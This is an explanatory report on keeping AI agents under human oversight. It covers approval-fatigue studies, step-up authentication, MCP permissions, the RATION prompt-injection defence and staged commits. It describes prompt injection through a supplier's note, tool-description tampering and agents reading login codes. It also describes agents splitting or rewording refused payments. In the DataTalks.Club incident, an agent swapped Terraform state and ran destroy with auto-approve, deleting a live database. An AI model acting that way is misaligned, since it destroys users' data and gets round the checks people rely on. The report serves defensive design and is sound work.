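The researchers divided each person's reviews into ten groups, from earliest to latest. Reviewers approved 27.9% of the changes in the first group and 42.4% in the last. A simpler comparison between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviewing period shows a smaller rise, from 30.1% to 36.8%. Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on particular lines of code, with the average falling from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

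Yu and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in approval of agents' code. The median size of the changes stayed about the same, which is evidence against reviewers having had easier work later on. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell from 37.8% in January 2025 to 29.1% in June, while approval of agents' code rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, so reviewers don't seem to have become more lenient about everything.

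The researchers also tried to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the calendar date. Approval tended to rise with experience for 65% of the reviewers they could analyse, and with the date for 46%. But the two are hard to tell apart, because each person's experience grows as the date advances and the median reviewer did only 17 reviews.

The study's biggest weakness is that it has no direct measure of code quality. The coding agents received updates during 2025, and if their code improved, reviewers were right to approve more of it and had less to comment on. The comparison with human-written code doesn't rule this out, because better agents would produce the same divergence. Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation and may be right, but the evidence shows only that scrutiny fell, not that reviewers missed more mistakes as a result.

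In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 33.6% of practitioners said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. On another question, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee had worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests began to look alike. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of being faster.

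Salerno and colleagues conclude that products that learn from a user's past approvals shouldn't treat repeated clicks on "allow" as a standing preference. Someone who clicks "allow" 40 times may be tired or in a hurry, and the software could make a permanent rule out of a lapse of attention.

In the same survey, 76.6% of practitioners said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands. The testers may have cared less because they had nothing at stake, or practitioners may overestimate how closely they look.

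Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers and found that those who review an agent's code carefully don't necessarily review its actions carefully. Among the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, and the difference could easily be due to chance. This matters because a deleted file or a leaked password may leave no trace in the finished code.

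Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful either. Of those who were aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't aware of any. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues accounted for how much people used agents. Perhaps people who approve actions freely run into more problems and so know of more. The answers are also self-reported, and approving a familiar, low-risk action at a glance can be sensible.

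Developers who inspected the exact lines of code that had changed were less likely to approve several risky types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets. Wu and colleagues suggest that the list of changes gives people something concrete to check.

### Poor reviewers or poor prompts

Anthropic concludes that automated review is at least as safe as a typical user who clicks through prompts. A sceptic could accept the numbers but object that the prompts were badly designed. A developer who gets a hundred requests a day, most of them harmless and each showing only a line of code, will stop reading them. On this view, the experiment tested a bad way of asking people, and careful review of a few important actions remains untested.

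A small experiment supports the sceptic. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 agent actions each, using one of four screens. In one scenario, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only the request has no reason to refuse.

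| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The exact action, the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

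Better information cut the miss rate by more than half, and reviewers rejected only a few more harmless requests. Most of the improvement came from simply showing people the relevant facts. Organising those facts lowered the miss rate by an estimated further 7.9 percentage points after adjustment, but this gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The organised screen also didn't help when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 such requests with it, and the same number with the plain log.

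The volunteers had favourable conditions, however. Half of the requests were dangerous, which probably kept them more alert than a manager who sees one dangerous request a month. Twelve decisions are also too few to cause much fatigue. The miss rate of 24.2% is therefore closer to what attentive people can achieve than to what they would do at work.

Review also takes time. At 33 seconds per payment, a manager would need almost two hours to review all 200 of the payables agent's daily payments, but less than three minutes to review five. A screen that takes this long to read is practical only if something else has already handled most of the payments.

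*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that people review requests more carefully when they have fewer of them. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions.

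For another group, a model let eight harmless actions through and flagged the other ten for review, including all seven that went too far. People blocked only 53.9% of the requests about those seven actions, slightly less than the people who had reviewed everything. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about.

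Yan counted an action as overreach if the task didn't call for it, which is a much lower bar than danger, so some of these approvals weren't really mistakes. Most participants, for example, were happy to let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, even though nobody had asked it to. The session also had at most 18 actions, so it couldn't show whether fewer requests would help someone who otherwise gets hundreds. Still, the result suggests that if a model picks out suspicious actions and leaves the decision to a person, the person may simply approve them.

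The case for automated review of routine coding commands is good, because most users' alternative is a stream of terse prompts, and people catch very little that way even when they are fresh. It is still unclear whether automated review is also better than a person who reviews only a few consequential actions a day with the evidence on screen. An experiment to settle this would need to test professional reviewers on their own systems, keep dangerous requests as rare as they are in real life, and vary the number of requests each reviewer gets.

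The payables company could measure its own manager's catch rate. It could have the classifier check all 200 payments, send only the large or doubtful ones to the manager, and plant a false invoice among those every two weeks. The checkpoint would be set to stop the planted invoice whatever the manager decided. If the manager caught 20 of the 26 planted in a year (invented figures again), the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 58% to 89%. That range is wide, but it would be enough to distinguish a manager who reads the requests from one who clicks through them.

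## Step-up authentication when risk rises

A manager's careful review of each request protects the company only if the manager is the one approving it. Step-up authentication is meant to stop someone who has taken over the manager's browser from approving payments in the manager's name.

Suppose a finance clerk logs in to the company's bank with a password at 9 a.m., and the connector uses that login to pay ordinary invoices. At 3 p.m., the payables agent proposes paying $4,000 to a supplier that the company has never paid before. The bank refuses the request and replies that it requires a fingerprint check on the clerk's phone, completed within the last few minutes. The clerk completes the check, which an intruder who controlled only the clerk's browser could not do. The login server then issues a stronger, short-lived credential, and the connector uses it to repeat the request.

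### The six messages of RFC 9470

The internet standard by Bertocci and Campbell, RFC 9470, specifies how software should exchange these messages. It relies on access tokens, which are pieces of data that software attaches to a request to show what it may do and on whose behalf. In the payables example, the exchange would go like this:

1. **Request.** The connector asks the bank to make the payment and attaches the token from the morning's login.
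2. **Challenge.** The bank refuses with an error named `insufficient_user_authentication`. It adds a list of the login methods it will accept (`acr_values`), the maximum number of seconds since the user last responded to a login prompt (`max_age`), or both.
3. **Login request.** The connector sends the clerk's browser to the login server and passes on the bank's requirements.
4. **New token.** The clerk logs in as required, and the login server issues a token that contains or points to a record of how and when this happened.
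5. **Repeated request.** The connector asks for the payment again with the new token.
6. **Check.** The bank compares the token with its requirements and makes the payment.

The recorded login time doesn't change when software renews a token. An agent that has run on renewed tokens since Monday therefore still presents Monday's login time on Thursday. A bank that sets `max_age` to 600 seconds will ask for a new login.

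If the clerk has lost the phone and can't meet the requirement, the login server should return an error instead of a weaker token. Otherwise the connector could get stuck in a loop, collecting tokens too weak for the bank to accept.

The new token may expire quickly, so the connector would trigger constant prompts if it used that token for routine invoices. Bertocci and Campbell suggest that in such cases the software keep both tokens and choose between them for each request. This also seems safer for the payables company, because the connector can discard the new token after the one payment that needed it.

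However, a fresh login isn't tied to a particular payment. In the standard's example, the new token is valid for 2,800 seconds (almost 47 minutes) and carries a general permission to make purchases. A hijacked agent could wait for the clerk to log in for a real payment and then send a second one with the same token. A short `max_age` leaves less time for this, since the bank checks the age of the login on every request, but doesn't prevent it.

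The standard also lets the bank decide when a challenge is necessary. It assumes that a user is at a browser, which is often untrue when an agent works overnight.

### Asking on another device

*OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) describes a method, usually known as CIBA, that doesn't need the browser. The software sends a request directly to the login server and identifies the person to contact, for example by phone number. The server immediately returns a reference number and an expiry time, which is 120 seconds in the standard's example. It then contacts the person on a separate device, usually a phone, where they prove their identity and approve or refuse the request.

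While the software waits for the person's response, it can check the server for the result at intervals (at least five seconds apart by default), receive a notice that the result is ready, or have the server deliver the tokens directly. If the person refuses or doesn't respond in time, the software gets an error and no token. The reference number stops working once the software has exchanged it for a token.

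CIBA's intended uses include a bank teller identifying a customer and a shopper approving a payment at a till. The OpenID Foundation publishes CIBA and a version of it for financial services, which gives the example of someone paying at a fuel station.

In these settings, the person can see two screens. CIBA lets the software attach a short message that appears on both, so the customer can check that the prompt on the phone belongs to the purchase at the till. The standard's example message is the code "W4SCT". That code would be useless to a clerk at home whose agent is paying invoices at the office, because the clerk has no second screen to compare it with. A message such as "$4,000 to a new supplier, account ending 2291" would be more useful. As with the manager's approval screen, the checkpoint should write this message from the frozen request.

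In June 2026 the OpenID Foundation (2026) announced a draft standard that extends this idea from logins to other requirements an organisation might set, such as a manager's consent or a risk assessment. In its example, an agent tries to pay a vendor more than a set threshold. The system tells the agent that the payment can't go ahead yet and what is required, and the agent keeps a reference to the pending request so that it can resume later. After the manager approves, the system applies its rules again before allowing the payment. This response might also discourage the agent from looking for a way around the refusal. Nick Davis, a vice president at the login company Okta, says in the announcement that agents work around such refusals in increasingly complex ways, though Okta has a commercial interest in the remedy.

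### Wider access under the Model Context Protocol

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to other software. MCP's *Authorization* (2026) has its own step-up procedure, but it deals with permissions, called scopes. A token might include a scope for reading files but not for writing them.

If an agent's token lacks a scope that an operation needs, the tool's server should refuse with the error `insufficient_scope` and list all the required scopes at once, so that the user doesn't have to consent several times for one operation. The agent's software adds these scopes to the ones it had already requested, seeks a new token for the whole set, and retries. It should give up after a few failures. Software that acts on its own behalf, with no user to ask, may stop at the first refusal.

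The protocol calls this the "Step-Up Authorization Flow", which is easy to confuse with step-up authentication. WorkOS's post *MCP* (2026) explains the difference with an agent that is about to delete a production database. The user granted it administrator access three hours earlier, so the token has the right scope and the deletion goes ahead. The server has no standard way to check whether the user is still there. WorkOS sells login software for this situation, but the post's description matches the protocol. RFC 9470 isn't on MCP's list of supported standards, and the `insufficient_scope` error has no field for the age or strength of a login.

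Using the permission procedure as a substitute could even increase the risk. If a server detects signs that nobody is watching an agent and responds by requiring a wider scope, the agent may return with more permissions than it had before.

The rule about combining scopes has a similar drawback, because it lets permissions accumulate. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, presents it as a clarification that helps with long-running tasks, since an agent keeps earlier permissions when it gains new ones. But an agent that needed write access to one file at ten o'clock may still have it at four, when it reads an email containing planted instructions. Keeping a separate token for the sensitive operation, as Bertocci and Campbell suggest for logins, would avoid this.

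Authorization is optional in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and these rules apply only to connections over the web. A tool that runs on the clerk's own computer gets its credentials from the local environment, so it may never issue a challenge. When a tool does issue one, the agent's software has to pass it on to the user. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a forum post from February, a user of the coding editor Cursor reported having to log out completely and start again to grant a missing permission. That is one person's experience with one version, but it shows how a request can be correctly refused without the user getting a direct way to grant the missing permission.

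Until MCP has a standard request for a fresh login, WorkOS recommends that the server open a web page where the user logs in again and approves the operation. The server must check who opens the page. Otherwise an attacker could start a request, trick someone else into opening the link, and benefit from that person's login. WorkOS also advises tying the approval to one user and one exact operation, and letting the agent use it only once.

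### Calculating when a challenge is worthwhile

None of these standards sets how risky an action must be before the service interrupts someone. A company can estimate this from its own records. Suppose, using invented figures, that 0.1% of the payables agent's proposed payments are bad, and that the payee is new in 60% of the bad payments and 5% of the good ones.

Of 100,000 payments, 100 would be bad, and 60 of those would go to a new payee. Of the 99,900 good ones, 4,995 would also go to a new payee. The chance that a payment to a new payee is bad is therefore

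60 / (60 + 4,995) ≈ 1.2%,

about twelve times the average. On a payment of $4,000, the expected loss rises from $4 to about $47. If an interruption costs $5 of the clerk's time, it isn't worthwhile for an average payment but looks worthwhile for this one.

This assumes that the challenge stops every bad payment, which it won't. If the agent has misread an invoice, the clerk may well approve the payment with a fingerprint without noticing the mistake. The challenge pays for itself only if it prevents at least $5 of the $47 expected loss, or about 11%. A company with frequent account takeovers would probably reach that figure, but one whose bad payments are nearly all honest mistakes might not.

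At 200 payments a day, the rule would produce about ten challenges a day. One challenge in 84 would concern a bad payment, so the clerk would see one about every eight working days, which may be rare enough for approval fatigue to set in. The rule also misses the 40% of bad payments that go to known payees. The expected loss on a $4,000 payment to a known payee is only about $1.70, so a $5 challenge isn't worth it unless there is another warning sign.

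The company can combine warning signs by multiplying odds. Before it looks at the payee, the odds of a bad payment are 1 to 999. A new payee is 12 times as common among bad payments as among good ones, so the odds become 12 to 999. If night-time requests are ten times as common among bad payments, a new payee at night brings the odds to 120 to 999, a chance of about 11%. This is valid only if the two signs are unrelated among good payments and among bad ones. If the company sets up most of its new suppliers overnight, the night-time request adds little information, and 11% is much too high.

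Few agent products seem to have worked this way. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) reviewed 21 of them, as of April 2026, in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*. Fifteen asked users to approve actions during a task, but the researchers classified none as adapting these requests to risk. The classifiers in Claude Code and Codex now do something close to that.

### How RATION measures an agent's risk

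A payment has an amount and a payee, but many of an agent's other actions have no obvious measure of risk. In *RATION* (2026), Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI search company Perplexity, use simple counts. Their software tracks an agent's total tool calls, the calls that change data or contact a third party, and the tokens the model uses.

Before a task starts, a language model sorts it into a category, such as scheduling a meeting. For each category, the software has a list of tools agents normally use and a threshold for each count, set at the 95th percentile of past runs without attacks. The language model also extracts limits from the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend.

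An ordinary program then checks each tool call. If a call breaks one of the user's limits or uses a tool that isn't on the list, the program blocks it. If a count goes over its threshold, the program holds the call, prompts the agent to reconsider, and raises the threshold to 1.5 times its previous value. A threshold of 10 would rise to almost 34 after three holds, so this method slows the agent down but doesn't set a firm cap.

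Du and colleagues tested RATION against prompt injection on four sets of simulated tasks.

| Test set | Attacks that succeeded, without RATION | With RATION | User's task completed under attack, without RATION | With RATION |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% | 16.5% | 65.7% | 69.1% |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% | 1.4% | 55.1% | 57.3% |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% | 0.0% | 58.2% | 76.9% |
| ASB | 46.8% | 0.0% | 47.5% | 59.0% |

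These are large reductions, and unlike many of the 13 other defences tested, RATION barely impaired the agent's work when there was no attack. But the agents ran on GPT-5.4 for DTap and the much older GPT-4.1 for the rest, which the researchers chose partly because attacks still succeeded often enough to measure. The past runs also came from the same test sets, so they resembled the new tasks more closely than a company's records might.

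Most of the protection came from the limits in the user's request. On AgentDyn, these alone cut the rate of successful attacks from 53.7% to 9.1%. Adding the list of usual tools lowered it to 5.9%, and adding the thresholds on counts lowered it to 1.4%. On the telecom tasks in DTap, adding the thresholds did not change the number of successful attacks. RATION is therefore better evidence for enforcing the limits in the user's request than for measuring risk by counting.

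Counting was probably more useful where an agent went wrong by trying too hard. In one test, the user named a web page that was missing. Without a defence, the agent responded unsafely in 83.3% of runs, for instance by probing addresses nobody had asked it to visit. RATION reduced this to 0%, and the best of the other defences reduced it to 25.0%.

The researchers also let attackers adapt to the defence. On the telecom tasks, the two automated methods succeeded in 12.0% and 15.7% of attempts, mostly by tampering with tool descriptions. When the software restored the original descriptions before each run, both rates fell to 1.2%.

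In all of these tests, the agent itself was asked to reconsider. Du and colleagues suggest that an interactive product could ask the user instead, but they didn't test it. The payables company could require a fresh login when a count exceeds its threshold. It would also need a rule about money, because a $184,000 payment to a fraudster is a single tool call and might not exceed any of the thresholds.

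### Strong customer authentication in the EU

The EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires a form of step-up authentication for electronic payments. Unless an exemption applies, a bank or other provider must use strong customer authentication, which requires the payer to supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something only they know, such as a password; something only they have, such as a phone; and something they are, such as a fingerprint. The proofs must be independent, so that a thief who obtains one doesn't automatically get another.

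Unlike RFC 9470, Commission Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires payment providers to show the payer the amount and payee of an online payment, and to make the authentication code specific to both. If either changes, the code stops working, so a hijacked agent couldn't use the clerk's approval of $4,000 for one supplier to pay a different account.

One code may also cover a batch of payments, as long as it is tied to the batch's total and payees. That would be convenient for a company with 200 invoices a day, but a clerk would then approve up to 200 names with one fingerprint and might easily overlook a wrong one.

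The exemptions are meant to avoid challenges whose burden outweighs their benefit. A provider can skip authentication for an online payment of up to €30, but has to apply it again once the earlier payments since the last check exceed €100 in total or five in number. This running cap on unauthenticated spending prevents a thief from making small payments indefinitely.

A provider with a low fraud rate can also skip authentication for larger payments. The larger the payment, the lower the provider's fraud rate must be.

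| Largest exempt payment | Maximum fraud rate, cards | Maximum fraud rate, credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| €250 | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| €500 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

The provider calculates its fraud rate as the value of fraudulent payments divided by the value of all payments of that type. It must also screen each payment for warning signs, such as unusual spending or malware. If its fraud rate exceeds the limit for two quarters in a row, it loses the exemption. This gives the provider a reason to judge risk accurately, because too many mistakes would force it to challenge more of its customers.

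The European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank jointly reported in December 2025 that payment fraud in the European Economic Area totalled €4.2 billion in 2024, or about 0.002% of the value of all payments. They concluded that strong authentication was still effective against the kinds of fraud it was designed to prevent. Their previous report, from August 2024, found that card fraud rates were about ten times as high when the other party was outside the area, where strong authentication may not be required. International payments are also riskier for other reasons, so authentication doesn't explain the whole difference.

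### Rules written for a human payer

These rules are poorly suited to an agent that chooses what to buy and from whom. They require the payer to see the amount and the payee, but someone who asks an agent in the evening to book the cheapest suitable flight overnight can't see either before going to bed. The agent can wait until morning and risk losing the fare, or it can pay in a way that avoids the check.

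The exemptions don't help much. The low-value exemption runs out quickly. Another covers a series of payments only if each is for the same amount to the same payee. A payer can also list trusted payees, which suits a payables agent with long-standing suppliers but not an agent that looks for the best price.

Card payments that a merchant initiates under an earlier agreement, such as a subscription with a variable bill, fall outside the requirement after the customer has authenticated once to set up the agreement. A company could try to classify an agent's purchases this way, but they seem a poor fit because the agent is acting for the buyer, who may not have known which merchant it would choose.

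Giving the agent the password and access to the phone would defeat the purpose of requiring two proofs, because the password would no longer be something only the payer knows, and anyone who stole the agent's session would have both. PSD2 also requires payers to take reasonable steps to protect their login details, so a payer who hands them over may find it harder to recover stolen money.

A provider can skip strong authentication for payment systems that are available only to businesses, if the national regulator is satisfied that they are at least as secure. A payables agent using such a system could pay invoices without a fingerprint for each one, and the company would then depend on its own checkpoint. Consumers don't have this option. For them, the most promising approach is probably a signed mandate, in which the payer authenticates once and sets limits on what the agent may buy later.

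The EU is replacing these rules with a Payment Services Regulation, on which Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025. It keeps strong authentication and puts more responsibility on providers, which will have to refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as their bank. The current rules remain in force until the end of a transition period.

### What a fingerprint doesn't prove

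A successful challenge is good evidence that the principal was present and responded. It is much weaker evidence that the principal read the request, and almost no evidence that the action is wise. For example, a clerk can use a genuine fingerprint to approve a duplicate invoice, or a payment to a supplier whose name only looks right.

In Europe, users bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, according to the December 2025 report, largely because fraudsters had manipulated them into making the payments themselves. Authentication can work perfectly in such a case without stopping the fraud, since the account holder is approving the payment on their own phone.

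An agent could mislead its principal in the same way, with or without an attacker behind it. If the agent tells the clerk that a supplier has changed banks and that a prompt is about to arrive, the clerk may approve the prompt without thinking. Showing the payee and amount on the phone helps if the clerk checks them against something other than the agent's message. For a payment to a new account, the clerk could call the supplier on a number from the company's own records.

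Step-up authentication doesn't replace dual control, because the person who answers the challenge may be the same person who started the agent.

### When the agent can answer the challenge

The payables agent reads the company's email to collect invoices. If the bank sends login codes to the same inbox, the agent can read those too. Even an agent that nobody has hijacked might use a code to finish a payment, and the bank would record the challenge as passed even though no person had answered it.

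The same problem arises when an agent controls a desktop computer that displays the clerk's text messages, or a browser that stores the clerk's passwords and codes together. A second proof helps only if the agent can't reach it. NIST's digital identity guidelines rule out email for this kind of check because access to an inbox doesn't prove possession of a particular device.

The usual remedy is a separate device that the agent can't control and that requires a physical act, such as touching a security key or using a fingerprint reader on a phone. The company should also give the agent its own mailbox that receives only invoices. Account recovery needs the same protection, because an agent that can read a password-reset email or register a new phone can get around even a good security key. Another person should therefore approve password resets and new phone registrations.

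### When the prompts keep coming

An attacker may be able to get past a challenge by wearing down the person who can answer it. In September 2022, an attacker who had an Uber contractor's password repeatedly tried to log in. Each attempt sent the contractor an approval request, which the contractor refused at first but eventually accepted, according to Uber's account of the breach.

Bertocci and Campbell warn that a malicious service could abuse their standard to trigger prompts. As an optional defence, CIBA can require the user to give the software a secret code before the login server sends anything to the phone. The software isn't allowed to store the code, so an unattended agent couldn't use it. Fernandez and colleagues say that software that already has a session with the user, as in step-up authentication, should typically be allowed to skip the code. This exemption would often cover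 an agent's requests.

Other remedies work better for agents. The login server can limit how many prompts it sends in an hour and offer a button to report an unexpected one. When the person is at a screen, the server can require them to type a number shown there, so that an absent-minded tap isn't enough to approve the request.

An agent can also produce a stream of prompts without any malicious intent behind them. If the clerk refuses a $4,000 payment, the agent may split it into two payments of $2,000 or try again with a different description, and each attempt could trigger a new challenge. The checkpoint should apply the refusal to the whole invoice, however the agent splits or rewords the request, and hold further attempts until the clerk reopens the invoice.

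## Planning, previewing and applying changes in stages

A clerk can check a $4,000 payment on a phone screen because it has one amount and one recipient. But a change to a company's servers may create, alter and delete dozens of things at once, including some that the person who asked for it didn't expect. With a staged commit, someone can read the full list of effects before any of them happens.

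### How Terraform computes a preview

Terraform, a HashiCorp tool, creates and deletes servers, databases and networks at cloud providers such as AWS. The user describes the systems that should exist, called the desired state, and Terraform calculates which changes to make. It also keeps a file, the recorded state, that lists the systems it already manages.

In the planning stage, according to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, Terraform first looks up the recorded systems at the cloud provider and updates the record if any of them have changed. It then compares the record with the description. If *D* is the set of systems in the description and *R* is the set in the record, Terraform plans to

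- create everything in *D* that isn't in *R*,
- delete everything in *R* that isn't in *D*, and
- change anything in both whose settings differ.

Planning doesn't change any of the systems. The user can save the plan to a file, and HashiCorp says that applying a saved plan makes only the changes listed in it.

Suppose the payables company asks an agent to give its invoice system more capacity. While editing the description, the agent also removes a few lines that look unused. An invented and much shortened preview might look like this:

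```
+ create   server      invoice-reader-2
+ create   server      invoice-reader-3
~ change   server      invoice-reader-1    memory: 8 GB -> 16 GB
~ change   alarm       disk-space          threshold: 80% -> 90%
- delete   database    supplier-ledger

Plan: 2 to create, 2 to change, 1 to delete
```

The fifth line would delete the company's database of suppliers and payments. Terraform planned this deletion because the agent had removed some text from *D* while the database was still in *R*, even though the agent never wrote a command to delete it. Someone who reviewed only the agent's edit would see a few missing lines, but the preview lists the database by name.

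A tired reader could still miss it, especially in a real preview with hundreds of lines. Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single commands, but having a program check the list as well would be safer. Terraform can produce its output in a machine-readable form, so the checkpoint could refuse any plan that deletes a database unless a second person has approved that deletion. The company should also restrict who can open saved plans, because they store any passwords from the description in plain text.

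### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

On 26 February 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database for DataTalks.Club's online courses. Alexey Grigorev, who managed the system, described the loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, written under the name alexeyondata.

Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a different website to AWS. He added the site to the Terraform setup that already managed the course platform, though the agent had advised him to keep the two separate. Sharing the setup saved perhaps $5 to $10 a month. He had also changed computers recently, and Terraform's state file was still on the old one.

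At about 10 p.m., the agent ran the plan and started to apply it. Grigorev noticed a long list of systems to create, even though they already existed. Without the state file, *R* was empty, so Terraform planned to create everything in *D*. Grigorev stopped the agent, but it had already created some duplicates.

Grigorev asked the agent to identify the duplicates with the AWS command-line tool and delete only those. Meanwhile, he copied the Terraform folder from his old computer and pointed the agent to it so it could compare the two sets of systems. The agent unpacked the folder and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the older one, which described the live course platform.

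The agent then said it would use `terraform destroy` instead, reasoning that since Terraform had created the duplicates, it would be simpler for Terraform to remove them. This seemed logical to Grigorev, so he didn't intervene. But `terraform destroy` deletes everything in the record, as if *D* were empty, and the record now listed the live platform. At about 11 p.m., the agent ran the command with an option that skips Terraform's request for approval, deleting the database, the servers and the network, along with two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

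The automatic backups disappeared with the database. Grigorev upgraded to a support plan that added about 10% to his AWS bill, and AWS staff found a backup that he couldn't see from his own account. They restored the database 24 hours after the deletion. One of its tables had 1,943,200 rows.

The first preview was wrong because Terraform had computed it from an empty record. It still helped, since the mistake was big enough for Grigorev to spot. If the record had been only slightly out of date, the preview would probably have looked reasonable. Terraform users can also skip the step that updates the record, which makes planning faster but can make the plan wrong.

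A preview of the final command would have accurately listed the course database among the things to delete. But nobody reviewed one, because the same agent planned, approved and applied the change. Grigorev blames himself for delegating all three stages, which he says "removed the last safety layer".

### Who is allowed to apply the plan

Terraform normally shows the plan and waits for confirmation before applying it. HashiCorp's *terraform apply command* describes two ways to skip the confirmation. The user can set the `-auto-approve` option or pass Terraform a saved plan, which it treats as already approved even if the plan deletes resources. Anyone who can apply a saved plan, including an agent with the necessary credentials, can therefore approve it.

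The payables company could give its agent a read-only credential for the cloud account. The agent could then write descriptions and produce plans, while a separate account applied the plans that a person had reviewed. The reviewer should check the final plan because other changes to the systems can make an earlier draft out of date.

Grigorev now goes further and doesn't let agents run Terraform. He reads every plan and runs the destructive commands himself. He also moved the recorded state to shared storage, turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and made backups that Terraform doesn't manage. Every night, a program restores a copy of the database from the latest backup and checks that the copy works. The independent backups may be the most valuable change, since they would still help if he misread a plan.

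### Commands that come without a preview

Most commands that a coding agent runs have no planning stage. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. In 207 of them, the agent had done harm or somebody had demonstrated an attack. The other 83 described a weakness. In 40% of the cases with a known recovery outcome, the loss was at least partly permanent.

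Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed the user a command but not its effect on files. Some reports had both problems. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file.

People mostly publish reports when something has gone wrong, so the study is better evidence of how agents damage files than of how often they do.

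YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, lets the agent run a command first and shows the effects afterwards. The agent appears to be working on the real files, but YoloFS stores its changes separately. After each command, the agent gets a list of the files it created, changed or deleted, and it can return to an earlier version. At the end, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or discards them. The agent can't commit its own changes, a separation that was missing at DataTalks.Club.

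The researchers tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary command did hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in ten tasks and asked the user first in one. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it accepted the changes as normal, including a deployment script's deletion of the source code folder. YoloFS still held these changes for the user to review, but the experiment didn't test whether a person would have rejected them. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the lists of changes were easy to read.

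YoloFS didn't hinder ordinary work. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code succeeded 99% of the time with it and 98% without it. YoloFS also reduced the average number of requests to the user from 0.9 per task to 0.4. OpenAI's Codex, using its sandbox, also averaged 0.4.

Once an agent has read a secret, YoloFS can't undo that, so it can prompt the user before the agent opens a sensitive file. It also covers only files, so if a command sends an email, the email goes out whether or not the user later discards the changes.

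### Dry runs, database transactions and two-phase commit

There are several other ways to stage a change. They differ in what they hold back and in what state they leave things if the software crashes halfway.

| Method | What it holds back | When the change becomes final | What a crash leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | Everything, because it only simulates the command | When someone runs the command for real | Nothing from the simulation, but possibly half the changes from the real run |
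| Database transaction | All the changes to one database | When the database records the commit | None of the unfinished changes |
| Two-phase commit | Changes in several systems that have all promised to go ahead | When a coordinator records the decision to commit | Locked records, until the coordinator recovers |
| Isolated copy, merged later | Changes to the shared version | At the merge | An unfinished copy |
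| Sequence with compensation | Nothing | As each step runs | Completed steps that may need compensation |

A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. Terraform's planning stage is an elaborate example. A dry run must predict the real run correctly and change nothing itself. The second condition is harder to check than it seems. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a database query that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, may not be read-only, because it may call functions that do more than read.

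A database transaction groups several changes so that either all of them take effect or none do. If the payables agent marks 200 invoices as paid in one transaction and the power fails after 120, the database restarts with none of them marked. That works well for the ledger, but the bank isn't part of the transaction. If the bank has already made 120 payments, the ledger wrongly shows those invoices as unpaid, and the agent may pay them again.

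Sun, Wang and Li (2026), in *Agentic Transaction*, propose applying the guarantees of database transactions to an agent's whole task. Their "all or nothing" guarantee is weaker than a database's, since the software can only undo or compensate for recoverable effects. They report a 10.6% improvement over existing agents on data-analysis tasks, but this doesn't show that their agent does less harm.

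Two-phase commit extends a transaction to several systems. Suppose the company wants the bank to pay an invoice and the ledger to mark it as paid, or neither. A coordinating program first sends both systems a request to prepare. Each one checks that it can make the change, locks the records involved and confirms that it will commit if instructed. If both confirm, the coordinator records the decision and instructs them to commit. If either can't, it instructs both to cancel. If the coordinator crashes after both confirm but before it sends a decision, neither system can safely commit or cancel on its own, so the records stay locked until the coordinator recovers.

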